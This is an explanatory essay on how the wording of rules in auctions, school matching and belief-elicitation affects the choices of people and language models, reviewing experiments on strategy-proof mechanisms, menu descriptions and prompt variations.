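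Something specific to the list made GPT-5.2 cooperate less. The three personas do differ in wording. The prose begins with "You are a strategic participant" and mentions staying competitive at the end of a sentence about something else. The list makes "Stay strategic and competitive" a separate instruction, which might give it more weight. But the table has a row with exactly those words, and GPT-5.2 cooperated almost as much with the table as with the prose.

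The risk description is worse because it labels cooperation "safer but vulnerable" and defection "riskier", which the payoffs contradict. In each round, cooperating yields 3 or 0 and defecting yields 5 or 1, so the worst result of defecting is better than the worst result of cooperating. Retaliation in later rounds could justify the claim, but the prompt doesn't include that explanation. The moral description is cleaner, apart from loaded words such as "exploit".

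Comparing the persona and game columns is also problematic. GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98% of rounds with the prose persona, yet the comparison of descriptions, which also used the prose persona, found a rise of 19 points. A rise that large requires a starting rate of 81% or lower, so some other part of the prompt probably differed between the two experiments.

The researchers also ran the personas against four fixed opponents, programs that always cooperate, always defect, choose at random or play tit-for-tat. This shows how much of the effect comes from two models reacting to each other. Changing prose to bullets moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 points on average against the fixed opponents and by 75 against a copy of itself. The effect was also larger between copies for Claude (78 points, up from 32) and Gemini (36, up from 7), but smaller for DeepSeek (1, down from 10).

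Playing against a copy can amplify the effect of a new format. Suppose a player opens with C with probability q, and goes on cooperating only if both players opened with C. Lasting cooperation then has probability q against a program that always cooperates, and q² against a copy of the player. If a new format lowers q from 0.9 to 0.6, the probability of lasting cooperation falls by 30 percentage points against the program and by 45 points, from 81% to 36%, against the copy.

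Playing against a copy can also shrink the effect of a change in the prompt, because a copy can punish what a fixed program tolerates. Two personas may both settle into steady cooperation with a copy that retaliates, yet differ in how they treat an opponent that never does. The change from prose to table may be an example. It moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 59 points on average against the fixed opponents but by only 1 point against a copy. Someone who tested the two formats only on pairs of GPT-5.2 would have concluded they were interchangeable.

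## How people respond to different descriptions of auctions and school matching

In a strategy-proof auction or school match, no report gets a participant a better result than the truthful one. Experimenters can therefore count people's mistakes under each description of the rules and see whether a new description reduces or increases them. In a repeated dilemma, it is hard to say whether a new wording makes play better or worse, because the best move depends on how the other player will respond.

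### Why truthful bidding is best in a second-price auction

Suppose a painting is worth $10 to you, and the highest other bid is m. If you win it in a second-price auction, you pay m and gain 10 − m. Your bid doesn't appear in that formula, so it affects only whether you win. The table shows your profit from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | You bid $8 | You bid $10 | You bid $12 |
|---|---|---|---|
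| $7 | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| $9 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| $11 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| $13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding $12 instead of $10 changes the result only if m is between 10 and 12, and then you pay more than the painting is worth to you. Bidding $8 changes it only if m is between 8 and 10, and then you miss a profitable purchase. The same argument works for every other bid, so bidding your value is never worse than bidding any other amount.

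People nevertheless tend to bid too high, as Kagel and Levin found in 1993. A higher bid wins more often, and bidders can easily overlook that none of the extra wins are worth having. The models that Zhu and colleagues tested bid too low on average.

People make similar mistakes even when they have no rivals. Zhang (2026), in *Recognizing Dominance through Local Improvement*, describes an experiment by Cason and Plott (2014) that works like a second-price auction against a random price. Participants had a card worth exactly $2 and had to state a single price for it. Five out of six stated the wrong price on their first decision.

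### How deferred acceptance works

Deferred acceptance assigns students to schools in many cities, and American hospitals use a version of it to recruit new doctors. Each student submits a ranking of the schools, and each school has a priority order over the students. In each round, every student without a place applies to the highest school on their list that hasn't yet rejected them. Each school keeps its highest-priority applicants, up to its number of seats, and rejects the others. It can still reject a student it kept earlier if someone with higher priority applies. The procedure ends and the places become final when no school rejects anyone.

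Here is an example with three students and three schools that have one seat each.

| Student | True ranking of schools | School | Priority order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Hill, Lake, Park | Hill | Cleo, Ben, Ana |
| Ben | Hill, Park, Lake | Lake | Ana, Cleo, Ben |
| Cleo | Lake, Hill, Park | Park | Ana, Ben, Cleo |

If all three submit their true rankings, Ana and Ben apply to Hill and Cleo applies to Lake. Hill keeps Ben and rejects Ana. Ana then applies to Lake, which drops Cleo for her. Cleo applies to Hill, which drops Ben for her, and Ben goes to Park. The final assignment is Ana to Lake, Ben to Park and Cleo to Hill.

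Listing Hill first did not hurt Ana's chances at Lake, though she may feel that she wasted her first choice on a school where she has the lowest priority. Lake admitted her as soon as she applied, even though Cleo had applied earlier. Listing Lake first could have lost her a place at Hill. If Ben had preferred Park, nobody else would have applied to Hill, and Ana would have got in with her true ranking, but she would have ended up at Lake if she had listed it first.

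Dubins and Freedman (1981) and Roth (1982) proved that students can never gain by misreporting, so truthful ranking is a dominant strategy for them. One example can't prove this, because it doesn't rule out cases where an early application sets off a chain of rejections that comes back to hurt the applicant. Applicants don't always rank truthfully, even when their careers are at stake. In the American residency match, Rees-Jones (2018) found that some applicants submitted rankings that conflicted with other evidence about their preferences.

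### When a dominant strategy is obvious

People find the dominant strategy more easily in an ascending clock auction than in a second-price auction, though the strategy is the same in both. In a clock auction, the price rises in small steps, bidders can drop out at any time, and the last one remaining wins and pays the price at which the final rival dropped out. Staying in until the price reaches your value is equivalent to submitting your value as a sealed bid in a second-price auction.

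In *Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*, Li (2017) proposed a definition that separates the two formats. A mechanism is obviously strategy-proof if, at every point where a player could first depart from the truthful strategy, the worst result of following it is at least as good as the best result of departing.

Suppose the item is worth $10 to you and the clock stands at $7. If you stay and plan to leave at $10, at worst you gain nothing. Leaving now always gains you nothing, so it can't be better. Once the price reaches $10, you gain nothing by leaving and at best nothing by staying. The clock auction therefore passes the test at every price.

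Bidding your true value in a sealed-bid second-price auction is dominant but not obviously dominant. If the item is worth $10 to you and you bid $10, the worst result is that you win nothing. If you bid $11, the best result is that you win at a very low price and gain almost $10. You have to compare the two bids case by case to see that $11 is no better. For example, if $11 would win at a price of $8, so would $10. Li proved that a strategy is obviously dominant exactly when a person who can't reason case by case could still recognise it as dominant.

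Whether a game meets the definition depends on the order of moves and what players know at each point, not on how the rules are worded. Li notes that even a hard multiple-choice mathematics quiz meets it, because each question has one correct answer.

To test the idea, Li had 144 students at Ohio State University bid in fixed groups of four. For ten rounds, half the groups played the sealed-bid auction and half played the clock auction. Every group then played ten rounds of an unfamiliar variant of its format, in which the winner paid a hidden extra charge of up to $3. The instructions gave no strategic advice. The table shows the average gap between the second-highest bid and the second-highest value, which measures how far mistakes moved the price.

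| Auction | Rounds | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Standard | 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| With hidden charge | 1–5 | $3.99 | $1.83 |
| With hidden charge | 6–10 | $3.69 | $1.29 |

These errors are large, since the winner of a standard auction could expect a profit of only about $4 if everyone bid truthfully. The clock still helped in the unfamiliar variant, so people's experience with ordinary auctions probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

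Li found the same pattern in a serial dictatorship, a mechanism in which people take turns to receive their favourite remaining prize. The wrong assignment resulted in 36% of games when players submitted complete rankings in advance, compared with 7% when they picked in turn. With 404 new participants playing a single round for stakes twelve times as high, the rates were 40% and 8%. The most common mistake in the rankings was to swap the two best prizes, as Ana would by putting Lake ahead of Hill.

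### How much of the clock's benefit comes from presentation

Besides changing the order of moves, the clock lets bidders see the price rise step by step, and in Li's experiment they could also see how many rivals remained. Breitmoser and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2022) repeated the auctions with intermediate versions to separate these features. In one version, people submitted a sealed bid and then watched a clock auction that removed them automatically when the price reached their bid. They made no choices after bidding, so this was still the sealed-bid auction with a different display of the result.

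Zhang reports that this passive clock closed about half of the gap in bidding errors between the sealed-bid auction and the full clock auction. Letting people bid live, but without seeing when rivals dropped out, makes the auction obviously strategy-proof. This closed a further 12% of the gap, which was not statistically significant. Showing bidders when rivals dropped out closed almost 40%, even though bidders can't learn what the item is worth to them from a rival's exit.

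So a change of presentation can produce much of the effect that Li attributed to a change in the game. But people need experience to benefit, because they first see the passive clock after they have bid. In the opening round, bids were off by 6 to 10 euros on average in the versions with live bidding, compared with 12 to 15 euros in the versions with sealed bids. Bids with the passive clock became as accurate as live bids within a few rounds. The passive clock also largely prevented the overbidding that developed in the plain sealed-bid auction, where about 40% of bids eventually exceeded the bidder's value by more than a euro.

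Zhang suggests that the clock helps by leading people to compare each bid with the next one up. Suppose the item is worth $3.50 to you, bids must be in whole dollars, and nobody wins if there is a tie. The best bid is then $4. To see that it beats $7, you have to think through three cases, in which the highest rival bid is $4, $5 or $6, but to see that it beats $5, you need only the case where that bid is $4. Bidding $5 would then win you the item for $4, which is more than it's worth to you. With a clock, bidders face a comparison like this at every step. Zhang acknowledges that the passive clock could also work by letting people learn from watching their own bids play out, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

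The evidence from matching is more favorable to Li's theory. Bó and Hakimov (2024) compared three versions of serial dictatorship. People played truthfully 72% of the time when they submitted complete rankings, and 75% when they picked one object at a time but could lose it and have to pick again. When each pick was final, which makes the mechanism obviously strategy-proof, the rate rose to 98%. However, people didn't get better objects than they had with provisional picks, so many of the mistakes that disappeared had probably been harmless.

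### Describing the options before the choice

Ashlagi and Gonczarowski proved in 2018 that deferred acceptance has no obviously strategy-proof version for most sets of school priorities. A school authority can still keep the mechanism and change how it is explained. *Strategyproofness-Exposing Mechanism Descriptions* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and Thomas, 2023) proposes a general way to do this, called a menu description. It describes the mechanism as first using only the other participants' reports to work out which results you could get, and then giving you the one you rank highest.

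The usual description of a second-price auction is that the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. A menu description could read:

> We look at everyone else's bids first. The highest of them becomes your price. If your bid is above your price, you get the item and pay your price. Otherwise, you get nothing and pay nothing.

The two descriptions give every bidder the same payoffs, so they differ only in wording. The second makes it easier to see why truthful bidding is safe. Your bid can't change your price, and bidding your value buys the item whenever the price is below that value.

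Every strategy-proof mechanism has a menu description, but some are cumbersome. For deferred acceptance, one such description involves rerunning the procedure for every ranking a student might submit. Gonczarowski and colleagues found a shorter one, which leaves the student out and runs the procedure in reverse, with schools making offers to the other students. The student can then get into any school that still has a free seat or gives them higher priority than a student it was matched with.

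In the example without Ana, Hill and Lake both make an offer to Cleo, and Park makes one to Ben. Cleo keeps Lake's offer and turns down Hill. Hill then makes an offer to Ben, who accepts it and turns down Park. Park next makes an offer to Cleo, who prefers Lake. Ana's menu is Lake, where she has higher priority than Cleo, and Park, which is empty. It excludes Hill, where Ben has higher priority than she does. Her true ranking gets her Lake, as it did before.

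Gonczarowski and colleagues tested menu descriptions on 200 people recruited online. Each person played ten rounds of a vote and ten rounds of a second-price auction against randomly drawn votes and bids. In the auction, 37% of bids were within 10 cents of the bidder's value under the usual description and 34% under the menu description. Given the standard errors, the menu description is unlikely to raise that share by more than about 7 points.

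The vote had three voters and five numbered candidates, and the middle vote won. The menu description told each voter that the candidates they could get were the two the others had voted for and any in between, and that the one closest to their own vote would win. People voted for their best candidate in 80% of rounds with this description and in 70% with the usual one. The share who did so in all ten rounds was 52% with the menu description and 26% with the usual one.

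One possible reason for the different results is that the two auction descriptions give almost the same information in a different order, while the two voting descriptions give different ways to calculate the winner. The menu description may also have confused some bidders. In answer to a comprehension question, 18 people who read it wrote that a winner pays their own bid, compared with 8 who read the usual description. Chance alone could produce a difference that large about 6% of the time.

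Menu descriptions were harder to understand in the vote as well. Of 100 people, 68 answered every comprehension question correctly at the first attempt, compared with 88 under the usual description. But those 68 voted truthfully in 87% of rounds, while the other 32 did so in 65%. Under the usual description, the rates were 70% for people who answered every question correctly at the first attempt and 67% for the rest, so knowing how to calculate the winner made little difference to how people voted.

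### Knowing the procedure and knowing that honesty is safe

*Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants* (Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues, 2024) reports a larger experiment that measured understanding separately from behaviour. The researchers recruited 255 people online and 287 at Cornell University. Each person competed with three computerised participants for four prizes of different values, and deferred acceptance always allocated the prizes. The five groups differed only in the description and training they received before ten paid rounds.

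Afterwards, everyone took an 18-question test of whether they understood that the mechanism was strategy-proof. Thirteen questions were abstract, such as whether a different ranking could have won a certain prize. The other five were about how to earn the most money.

| Description | What people learned | Score on the test | Truthful rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional procedure | How applications and rejections lead to the result | 56% | 56% |
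| Menu procedure | How to calculate which prizes you can get, and that you receive your highest-ranked one | 58% | 50% |
| Menu summary | That others' rankings determine which prizes you can get, and that you receive your highest-ranked one | 71% | 59% |
| Textbook definition | That no other ranking would get you a prize you placed higher on the ranking you submitted | 62% | 53% |
| Minimal | That the process takes rankings into account | 54% | 48% |

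The standard errors are 1 to 2 points for the test and 3 points for the rankings.

The traditional description taught people the procedure, and after training 76% could calculate a complete assignment correctly on their first try. But they scored hardly any better on the test than people who knew almost nothing about the mechanism, and more than half of them got all five practical questions wrong. Random guessing would rarely produce a score that low, so these people must have believed that they needed to strategise.

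Two of the comparisons are strict rewordings. In one, the menu summary and the textbook definition are mathematically equivalent, yet people given the menu summary scored 9 points higher on the test than those given the textbook definition. Both groups had practised on questions like those in the test, which gave them an advantage over the other groups, but their practice questions were almost identical, so practice can't explain the difference between them. Truthful rankings were 6 points more common with the menu summary, but the margin of error is about 8 points.

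The two full procedures also give every participant the same result for any set of rankings. The full menu version didn't improve understanding, and truthful rankings were 6 points less common with it, again within the margin of error. Only 44% of people could complete its three-step calculation on their first try. The extra detail probably made it harder to notice the two sentences that make a menu description useful.

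Behaviour differed most between the menu summary and the minimal description, by 11 points. That difference is probably more than chance, though it is the largest of ten possible comparisons. It is still modest compared with the 17-point difference in test scores, partly because understanding seems to improve behaviour only once it is nearly complete. People who scored below about 75% on the test ranked the prizes truthfully around half the time, whether their score was low or middling. Above 75 to 80%, most did so in 80 to 100% of rounds. The menu summary moved more people past that point than any other description, but it left many below it.

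That threshold doesn't prove that understanding causes truthful play. People took the test after the paid rounds, and someone who is good at puzzles may do well at both. The rounds were also designed to tempt participants to play untruthfully. Participants often had low priority for their most valuable prize and faced rivals who wanted it too, so the low rates of truthful play may not carry over to other settings.

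### When more detail makes reports less truthful

Explaining the incentives precisely can also backfire. Experimenters often ask people how likely they think an event is, and pay them according to a scoring rule, a formula that rewards accurate reports. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022) studied a popular one, the binarized scoring rule, which offers a chance of winning a fixed prize. In a standard version, someone who reports a probability r wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it doesn't. If the person's true belief is p, the overall chance of winning is

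p[1 − (1 − r)²] + (1 − p)(1 − r²) = 1 − p(1 − p) − (r − p)².

The last term is how much a person loses by misreporting. It is zero only when r equals p, so an honest report is best whatever the person believes. Yet Danz and colleagues found that people reported less truthfully when given detailed information about these incentives, and that false reports tended towards 50%.

This may be because seeing the numbers makes a dishonest report look attractive. Suppose you believe an event has a 20% chance of happening. If you report 30% instead, your chance of winning rises from 36% to 51% if the event happens, and falls from 96% to 91% if it doesn't. This lowers your overall chance of winning by 1 point, because the 15-point gain comes only one time in five and adds 3 points on average, while the 5-point loss comes four times in five and subtracts 4. Someone who compares only the 15 points with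 the 5 could think the higher report is better, but someone who knows only that honest reports give the best chance of winning never sees that comparison.

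## Language models in auctions and school matching with reworded rules

People bid more accurately when they watch the price rise, and a short explanation of why honesty is safe helps some of them rank options truthfully. Zhu and colleagues tried both approaches on language models. In their auctions, three bidders compete once for an item, and each bidder's value is a random whole number of dollars from 0 to 49. In their school match, four students compete for four schools with one seat each, and deferred acceptance assigns the places. A separate call to the model plays each bidder or student.

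The main experiments used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B. Zhu and colleagues chose these older models because they can follow the task but still make mistakes, so a better description of the rules could improve their choices.

In both tasks, the prompt contains the right answer. It states the bidder's value or the student's true ranking, so the model only has to copy that number or list to play truthfully.

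### From a sealed bid to a clock

In the clock version of the auction, the price rises in 50-cent steps, and at each price the model chooses whether to stay in. The price at which a bidder leaves counts as its bid. The table shows the average bid deviation (the bid minus the bidder's value) in dollars.

| Model | Sealed bid | Clock |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −0.5 | −0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −1.6 | −1.2 |
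| GPT-4o | −3.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −5.3 | −0.3 |

The two auction formats differ in more than wording. A bidder in a sealed auction has to name one number, while a bidder in a clock auction answers a series of yes-or-no questions, each with an easy right answer. So the table is better evidence of how well these models handle an easier task than of how they respond to wording.

Every average in the table is negative, which means the models bid too little, whereas people tend to bid too much. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025) found the same contrast in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*. In second-price auctions, GPT-4 models bid below their value 66% of the time and above it 12% of the time, while in Kagel and Levin's human experiment, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value. About a quarter of bids were truthful in both cases, so the error rate alone would not show this difference. A warning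 against overpaying might help people but make most of these models bid worse.

The first report on this work, *Evidence from the Synthetic Laboratory* (2024), stressed how much the models resembled human bidders. In a 2026 revision, Shah and colleagues conclude that the models do not reproduce human bidding, although the larger models without extended reasoning have difficulty with mostly the same auction formats as people do. They also report that Claude 3.5 Haiku was an exception to the underbidding, as two-thirds of its inaccurate bids were too high.

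The clock in Zhu and colleagues' experiment never showed the models when a rival had left, information that helps people. The revision compares people and models by their average error as a percentage of the average correct bid. People's error was 9.3% with sealed bids, 5.8% with a clock that hides exits and 3.5% with a clock that shows them. GPT-4o's was 10.7%, 0.5% and 0.8%, respectively. The human figures are approximate because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from published averages. The clock figures leave out the winners, who never reveal when they would have left.

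### Zero recorded errors in the school match

Zhu and colleagues measure the error in a ranking as the share of school pairs placed in the wrong order. Four schools form six pairs, so swapping two schools next to each other in the ranking gives an error of one in six, or 17%. When the models submitted complete rankings, the average error was 4.2%, equivalent to one such swap in every four rankings.

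A second version of the match asks one student at a time whether a particular school is their favourite of those left. A student who answers yes gets the school immediately. This format is obviously strategy-proof under the priorities in this experiment, which put students A and B ahead of C and D at every school. The recorded ranking error was zero for all four models, but this score doesn't count many of the mistakes a student can make.

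Suppose student A prefers school y to w, and w to the other two. The first question is whether w is A's favourite. If A wrongly answers yes, A gets w and loses the chance to get y. The log then contains only one school for A, so the software has no pair to check and records an error of zero.

Zhu and colleagues went back to the logs and checked each answer against the schools available at that moment. Claude made 16 mistakes in 194 decisions (8.2%) and Gemma made 3 in 210 (1.4%). Gemini and GPT-4o made none in 179 and 188 decisions, respectively. Claude's ranking error with complete lists was 5.8%, but that is a share of school pairs and the 8.2% is a share of decisions, so comparing them can't establish whether the new format helped Claude.

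In 13 of its 16 mistakes, Claude turned down its favourite school. The prompt may have encouraged this with its statement to the student that a refused school "remains available to you", although another student could take the school before the next question.

### Restating the payment rule

Zhu and colleagues then changed only the text, keeping the sealed bid and the complete ranking. A few of their texts restate a rule, while others add facts that follow from the rules or tell the model what to think about. If bids improve after a restatement, the clearer wording is the likely reason, but if they improve after advice, the model may simply have followed it.

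The purest restatement of the rules is a menu description of the second-price auction, which presents the highest rival bid as the bidder's "price to win". The average absolute bid deviation was $3.55 with this description and $3.20 with the usual one. Chance could easily produce that difference (p = 0.66), so the menu description did not detectably help language models, as was also the case with people.

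Shah and colleagues had reported that a menu description improved GPT-4's bids in the 2025 experiments. Those bidders played fifteen rounds and saw the results of each, and the researchers analyzed only the second-highest bid in each auction. Any of these differences, or the use of a single family of models, could explain the disagreement.

Another restatement describes the sealed-bid auction in terms of a rising clock without running one. The table gives the results from the 2026 revision, with the usual description first and the clock wording second. The error is again a percentage of the average correct bid.

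| Model | Average error | Bids within 2% of value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 11.8% → 6.2% | 28% → 45% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 8.1% → 7.1% | 28% → 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.0% → 9.3% | 62% → 37% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26.3% → 13.5% | 6% → 22% |

The clock wording roughly halved the error of the two least accurate models and nearly doubled the error of the most accurate one. Claude's average error fell slightly, but it made far fewer accurate bids. Its original bids were a mixture of good bids and overbids, while its bids under the clock wording were all a little too low. Shah and colleagues explain Gemini's result by saying that it was already close to truthful and had little to gain. That would explain a lack of improvement, but not a much larger error.

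People who saw a clock after submitting a sealed bid improved only after they had watched it run a few times. The models in this experiment bid only once, so GPT-4o and Gemma must have benefited from the description alone.

Zhu and colleagues also report that the average error across all four models fell from $3.20 to $2.24 with the clock wording. The fall is not statistically significant, since the models' errors changed in different directions. It also isn't independent evidence, because the two studies share lead authors, models and this type of prompt, and their averages agree so closely that they probably come from the same runs.

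Superficial changes made less difference. In 2025, Shah and colleagues rewrote their auction prompts in other styles, languages and currencies, and the overall results stayed the same.

### Adding facts that follow from the rules

Two texts that spell out what the rules imply worked better than either restatement. *Payoff Safety* tells the bidder to think of the bid as a maximum price, and adds that the bid determines whether the bidder wins, not what the bidder pays. *Payoff Tree* describes two paths, one where the bidder has the highest bid, wins and pays the second-highest bid, and one where the bidder has a lower bid, loses and pays nothing. It adds that the bid decides the path but doesn't set the payment.

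Payoff Safety reduced the average absolute deviation from $3.20 to $1.95, and Payoff Tree reduced it to $1.29. Both texts improved the bids of all four models. With Payoff Tree, GPT-4o's average deviation went from −$3.28 to −$0.86 and Gemma's from −$5.27 to −$2.34. Claude's average deviation hardly changed because its overbids and underbids had largely cancelled out, but its absolute deviation fell from $2.02 to $1.11.

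Neither text includes an instruction to bid one's value, but Payoff Safety comes close, because a bidder who takes "maximum price" literally will bid the most that the item is worth to it. Payoff Tree has no similar wording and worked better, so it is stronger evidence that these models can use a fact about the rules.

An added explanation could affect bids more than a change in the rules. With three bidders, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of a bidder's value in a first-price auction, where winners pay their own bid. It is the full value in a second-price auction and twice the value in a third-price auction. GPT-4o bid an average of 82%, 88% and 88% of its value in these three auctions across all the prompts that Zhu and colleagues tried. Switching from first-price to second-price rules therefore raised its bids by only 6% of its value. Adding the Payoff Tree explanation to the second-price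 rules raised them by $2.42, about 10% of the average value.

Models respond to some rule changes. Shah and colleagues simulated an auction like eBay's, in which bidders can raise their bids until a closing time. When the closing time was fixed, the winner made the decisive bid in the last scheduled period in 19 of 30 auctions. Under a rule that extended the auction after a late winning bid, this happened in 2 of 30.

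In the school match, Zhu and colleagues' version of Payoff Tree describes how a student who is rejected by one school moves on to the next. It lowered the average ranking error from 4.2% to 1.7%, and every model improved. A text called *Rejection Safety* explains that "Rejections only redirect, never eliminate", and that a student's ranking determines the order in which schools consider them, not whether they do. It lowered the error to 0.2%, or about one swap of neighbouring schools in 80 rankings.

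This is the largest proportional improvement in the study, but the text doesn't simply follow from the rules. Rejections never eliminate anyone here because there are as many seats as students and everyone ranks every school. With fewer seats, every school could reject a student. The text's second sentence is also inaccurate, because a school never considers a student who is kept by a school they ranked higher. A city could not safely copy this text into its instructions without checking it against the local rules.

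Zhu and colleagues treated Payoff Safety and Payoff Tree as two of their four main comparisons. Taken individually, the auction results for these two texts have p-values of 0.015 and 0.017. But the study tested twenty texts in the auctions, and even if none had any effect, on average one would have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

A standard correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and multiplies each by the number of tests divided by its place in the list. Three other texts had smaller p-values, so Payoff Tree comes fifth, and its corrected value is

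q = 0.017 × 20/5 = 0.068.

The same calculation gives 0.075 for Payoff Safety, which ranks fourth, but the procedure never gives a smaller p-value a larger q, so Payoff Safety's q is also 0.068. Both narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold. If the correction covers only the four main comparisons, both have a q of 0.034.

Zhu and colleagues also ran a stricter check that treats each model as a single observation, and neither result was significant. Four models may be too few for this check to produce a significant result. If the check works by reversing the sign of each model's effect, there are 16 possible patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/16, or 0.125, even when all four models improve.

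Adding a true fact to a prompt can favour one choice over another. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) used two prompts for bidders in a first-price auction. One included a reminder that lower bids mean lower payments and so higher profits when they win. The other included a reminder that higher bids are more likely to win. Both facts follow from the rules of the auction.

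### Questions, frames and personas

Zhu and colleagues also tried describing gains and losses, assigning the bidder an attitude to risk, or asking it to think about its rivals. None of these texts changes the best bid. The table shows the average absolute deviation with and without each text. The baselines differ slightly because each group of texts had its own comparison runs.

| Text | Average error | q |
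|---|---|---|
| What will the other bidders do? | $3.16 → $3.93 | 0.027 |
| What do the others think you will do? | $3.16 → $3.87 | 0.36 |
| All bidders are rational, and all know this | $3.16 → $2.13 | 0.027 |
| Outcomes as gains | $3.13 → $3.06 | 0.93 |
| Outcomes as losses | $3.13 → $3.73 | 0.93 |
| Payment out of an initial endowment | $3.13 → $4.00 | 0.10 |
| Risk-averse persona | $3.20 → $4.71 | 0.027 |

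The first text asks the model to predict what the other bidders will do, then asks whether this affects what it should do. The prediction shouldn't affect the model's bid, but a reader could reasonably suspect from the question that it should. All four models bid less accurately after reading this text.

The text about common knowledge of rationality improved bids, even though it also directs attention to the rivals. It ends with a question about whether all rational bidders would converge on one strategy, which suggests that a single right answer exists. What a question implies about the answer may therefore matter more than its topic.

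In the school match, asking about the other students' rankings raised the average error from 4.2% to 5.1%. Asking what the others believed about the student's own ranking raised it to 9.1%. Most of the increase came from Gemma, where the error rose from 2.6% to 14.3% with the second question. Gemini's error fell slightly with both questions.

Two prompts asked the models, playing students, to plan ahead by thinking through one or two rejections before ranking the schools. The average error rate rose to 7.8% with one step and 5.1% with two. With the one-step prompt, GPT-4o's error rate rose from 1.0% to 4.8% and Gemma's from 2.6% to 12.7%, but Claude and Gemini were largely unaffected. Zhu and colleagues suggest that tracing the rejections gives a model ideas for scheming without showing it that scheming is pointless.

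The one-step prompt replaces the full description of deferred acceptance with a shorter one, in which a student is matched to a school that accepts them. It leaves out that the school can still drop the student for someone with higher priority. Without that detail, the description also fits the Boston mechanism, in which acceptances are final. Under that mechanism, a student can lose a good second choice by ranking an unattainable school first, so an untruthful ranking can get the student a better match. Some of the models' mistakes may therefore have been sensible responses to an incomplete description.

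Zhu and colleagues list Rejection Safety in the same group of prompts, so it may also have come with a shorter description of the procedure. If it did, we can't attribute all of the improvement to the added sentences.

The loss frame gives the bidder a starting sum equal to the highest possible value and describes the outcomes as losses from it. Because the sum is fixed, it does not change which bid is best. The loss and endowment frames both made the models underbid more on average, but neither change is significant after the correction.

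Some of these texts do more than reword the rules. The gain frame tells bidders that they "cannot lose money", which is false for anyone who bids more than the item is worth to them. The loss frame urges them to think carefully about what they might lose. In the school match, most of the frames made rankings less accurate. The largest ranking error, about 12.6%, came with a text that compares the price at which you would sell something with the price at which you would buy it. Nobody buys or sells anything in a school match, so this text may simply have confused the models.

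**Attitudes to risk.** Someone with the risk-averse persona would pay only $4 for a coin toss worth either $0 or $10. Bidding your value is a dominant strategy for anyone who prefers more money to less, however much they dislike risk. But the persona increased the average error to $4.71, almost all of it from underbidding. A risk-seeking persona made Claude overbid by $8.40 on average. In the school match, the risk-averse persona raised the ranking error to about 19%.

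In their 2025 experiments, Shah and colleagues told some GPT-4 bidders that bidding their value was the dominant strategy, and their bids improved. They falsely told others that the dominant strategy was to bid half their value. These bidders did badly, but tried other bids after seeing that the advice didn't work. They had fifteen rounds in which to find this out, unlike a model that bids only once.

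### Stronger models

Zhu and colleagues also gave the auction texts to four stronger models: Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini. Under the usual description, these models' bids were off by an average of 3 cents. Payoff Safety, Payoff Tree and the clock wording did not change the average errors, because there was almost nothing left to correct.

The menu description made two of these models bid much less accurately. Claude Sonnet 5 had bid exactly its value under the usual rules, but with the menu description its bids were off by an average of $8.70. Gemini 2.5 Flash's error rose from $0.12 to $2.24. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid truthfully.

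Claude's error is about as large as if it had mistaken the game for a first-price auction. In the equilibrium of that auction, bidders bid two-thirds of their value. For the average value of $24.50, that bid is $8.17 too low under the second-price rule. Claude calculated this first-price bid in many of its written plans.

The menu description states the payment rule correctly but omits the phrase "second-highest bid", which is how most textbooks identify the auction. So a capable model lost more with this description, which was meant to show that honesty is safe, than any of the weaker models lost with the usual one. The result comes from one menu description, so another might not cause the same confusion.

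The stronger models are accurate in some auctions but not all. In the 2026 revision by Shah and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's error was 0.1% in first-price auctions and 0.2% in second-price auctions when each bidder knew what the item was worth to them. In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but bidders can only estimate its value. The winner is often the bidder who overestimated it most, so everyone should bid cautiously. GPT-5 mini's error in these auctions, measured on a separate scale based on profits, was 30% under the first-price rule and 15% under the second-price rule. A different description of the rules could still make a large difference in common-value auctions, but Shah and colleagues tested their clock wording only on the simpler second-price auction.

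### One match under three names

In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?*, Hoshino, Kitadai and Nishino (2026) kept the preferences and procedures the same and changed little besides the names. Five participants on one side submit rankings of five on the other. The researchers described them as job seekers and companies in a job market, students and high schools in an entrance exam market, or parents and nurseries in a nursery allocation market. They ran 100 trials in each condition with GPT-5.2 (extended reasoning switched off) and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

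The models submitted their true ranking about 95% of the time under deferred acceptance, in tests using two sets of preferences from a human experiment. People who read the same explanation of the procedure did so about 55% of the time. Under a variant of deferred acceptance that is not strategy-proof, the rate for people rose to about 70%, while the rate for the models fell to 87%. The models were therefore closer to what the theory predicts, even though nobody told them which procedure was strategy-proof.

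The names still affected the rate of truthful rankings, which averaged 58.2% across all conditions in the job market, 62.0% in the high school market and 62.1% in the nursery market. The difference of about 4 points between the job market and the other two is statistically significant.

These averages are too low to be consistent with the results for the individual procedures, probably because they count two negotiation markets, in which nobody submits a ranking, as zeros. Without those markets, the difference would be about 5 points.

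Most of the drop came from GPT-5.2, which was less truthful in the job market under deferred acceptance, the variant, and top trading cycles (a procedure in which participants trade places where they have priority). Misreporting can benefit a participant under the variant, so a different expectation about the other participants might justify a change there. Deferred acceptance and top trading cycles are strategy-proof, meaning that no participant can gain by misreporting whatever the others do, so a different expectation can't justify a change under either.

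## Why wording changes what models choose

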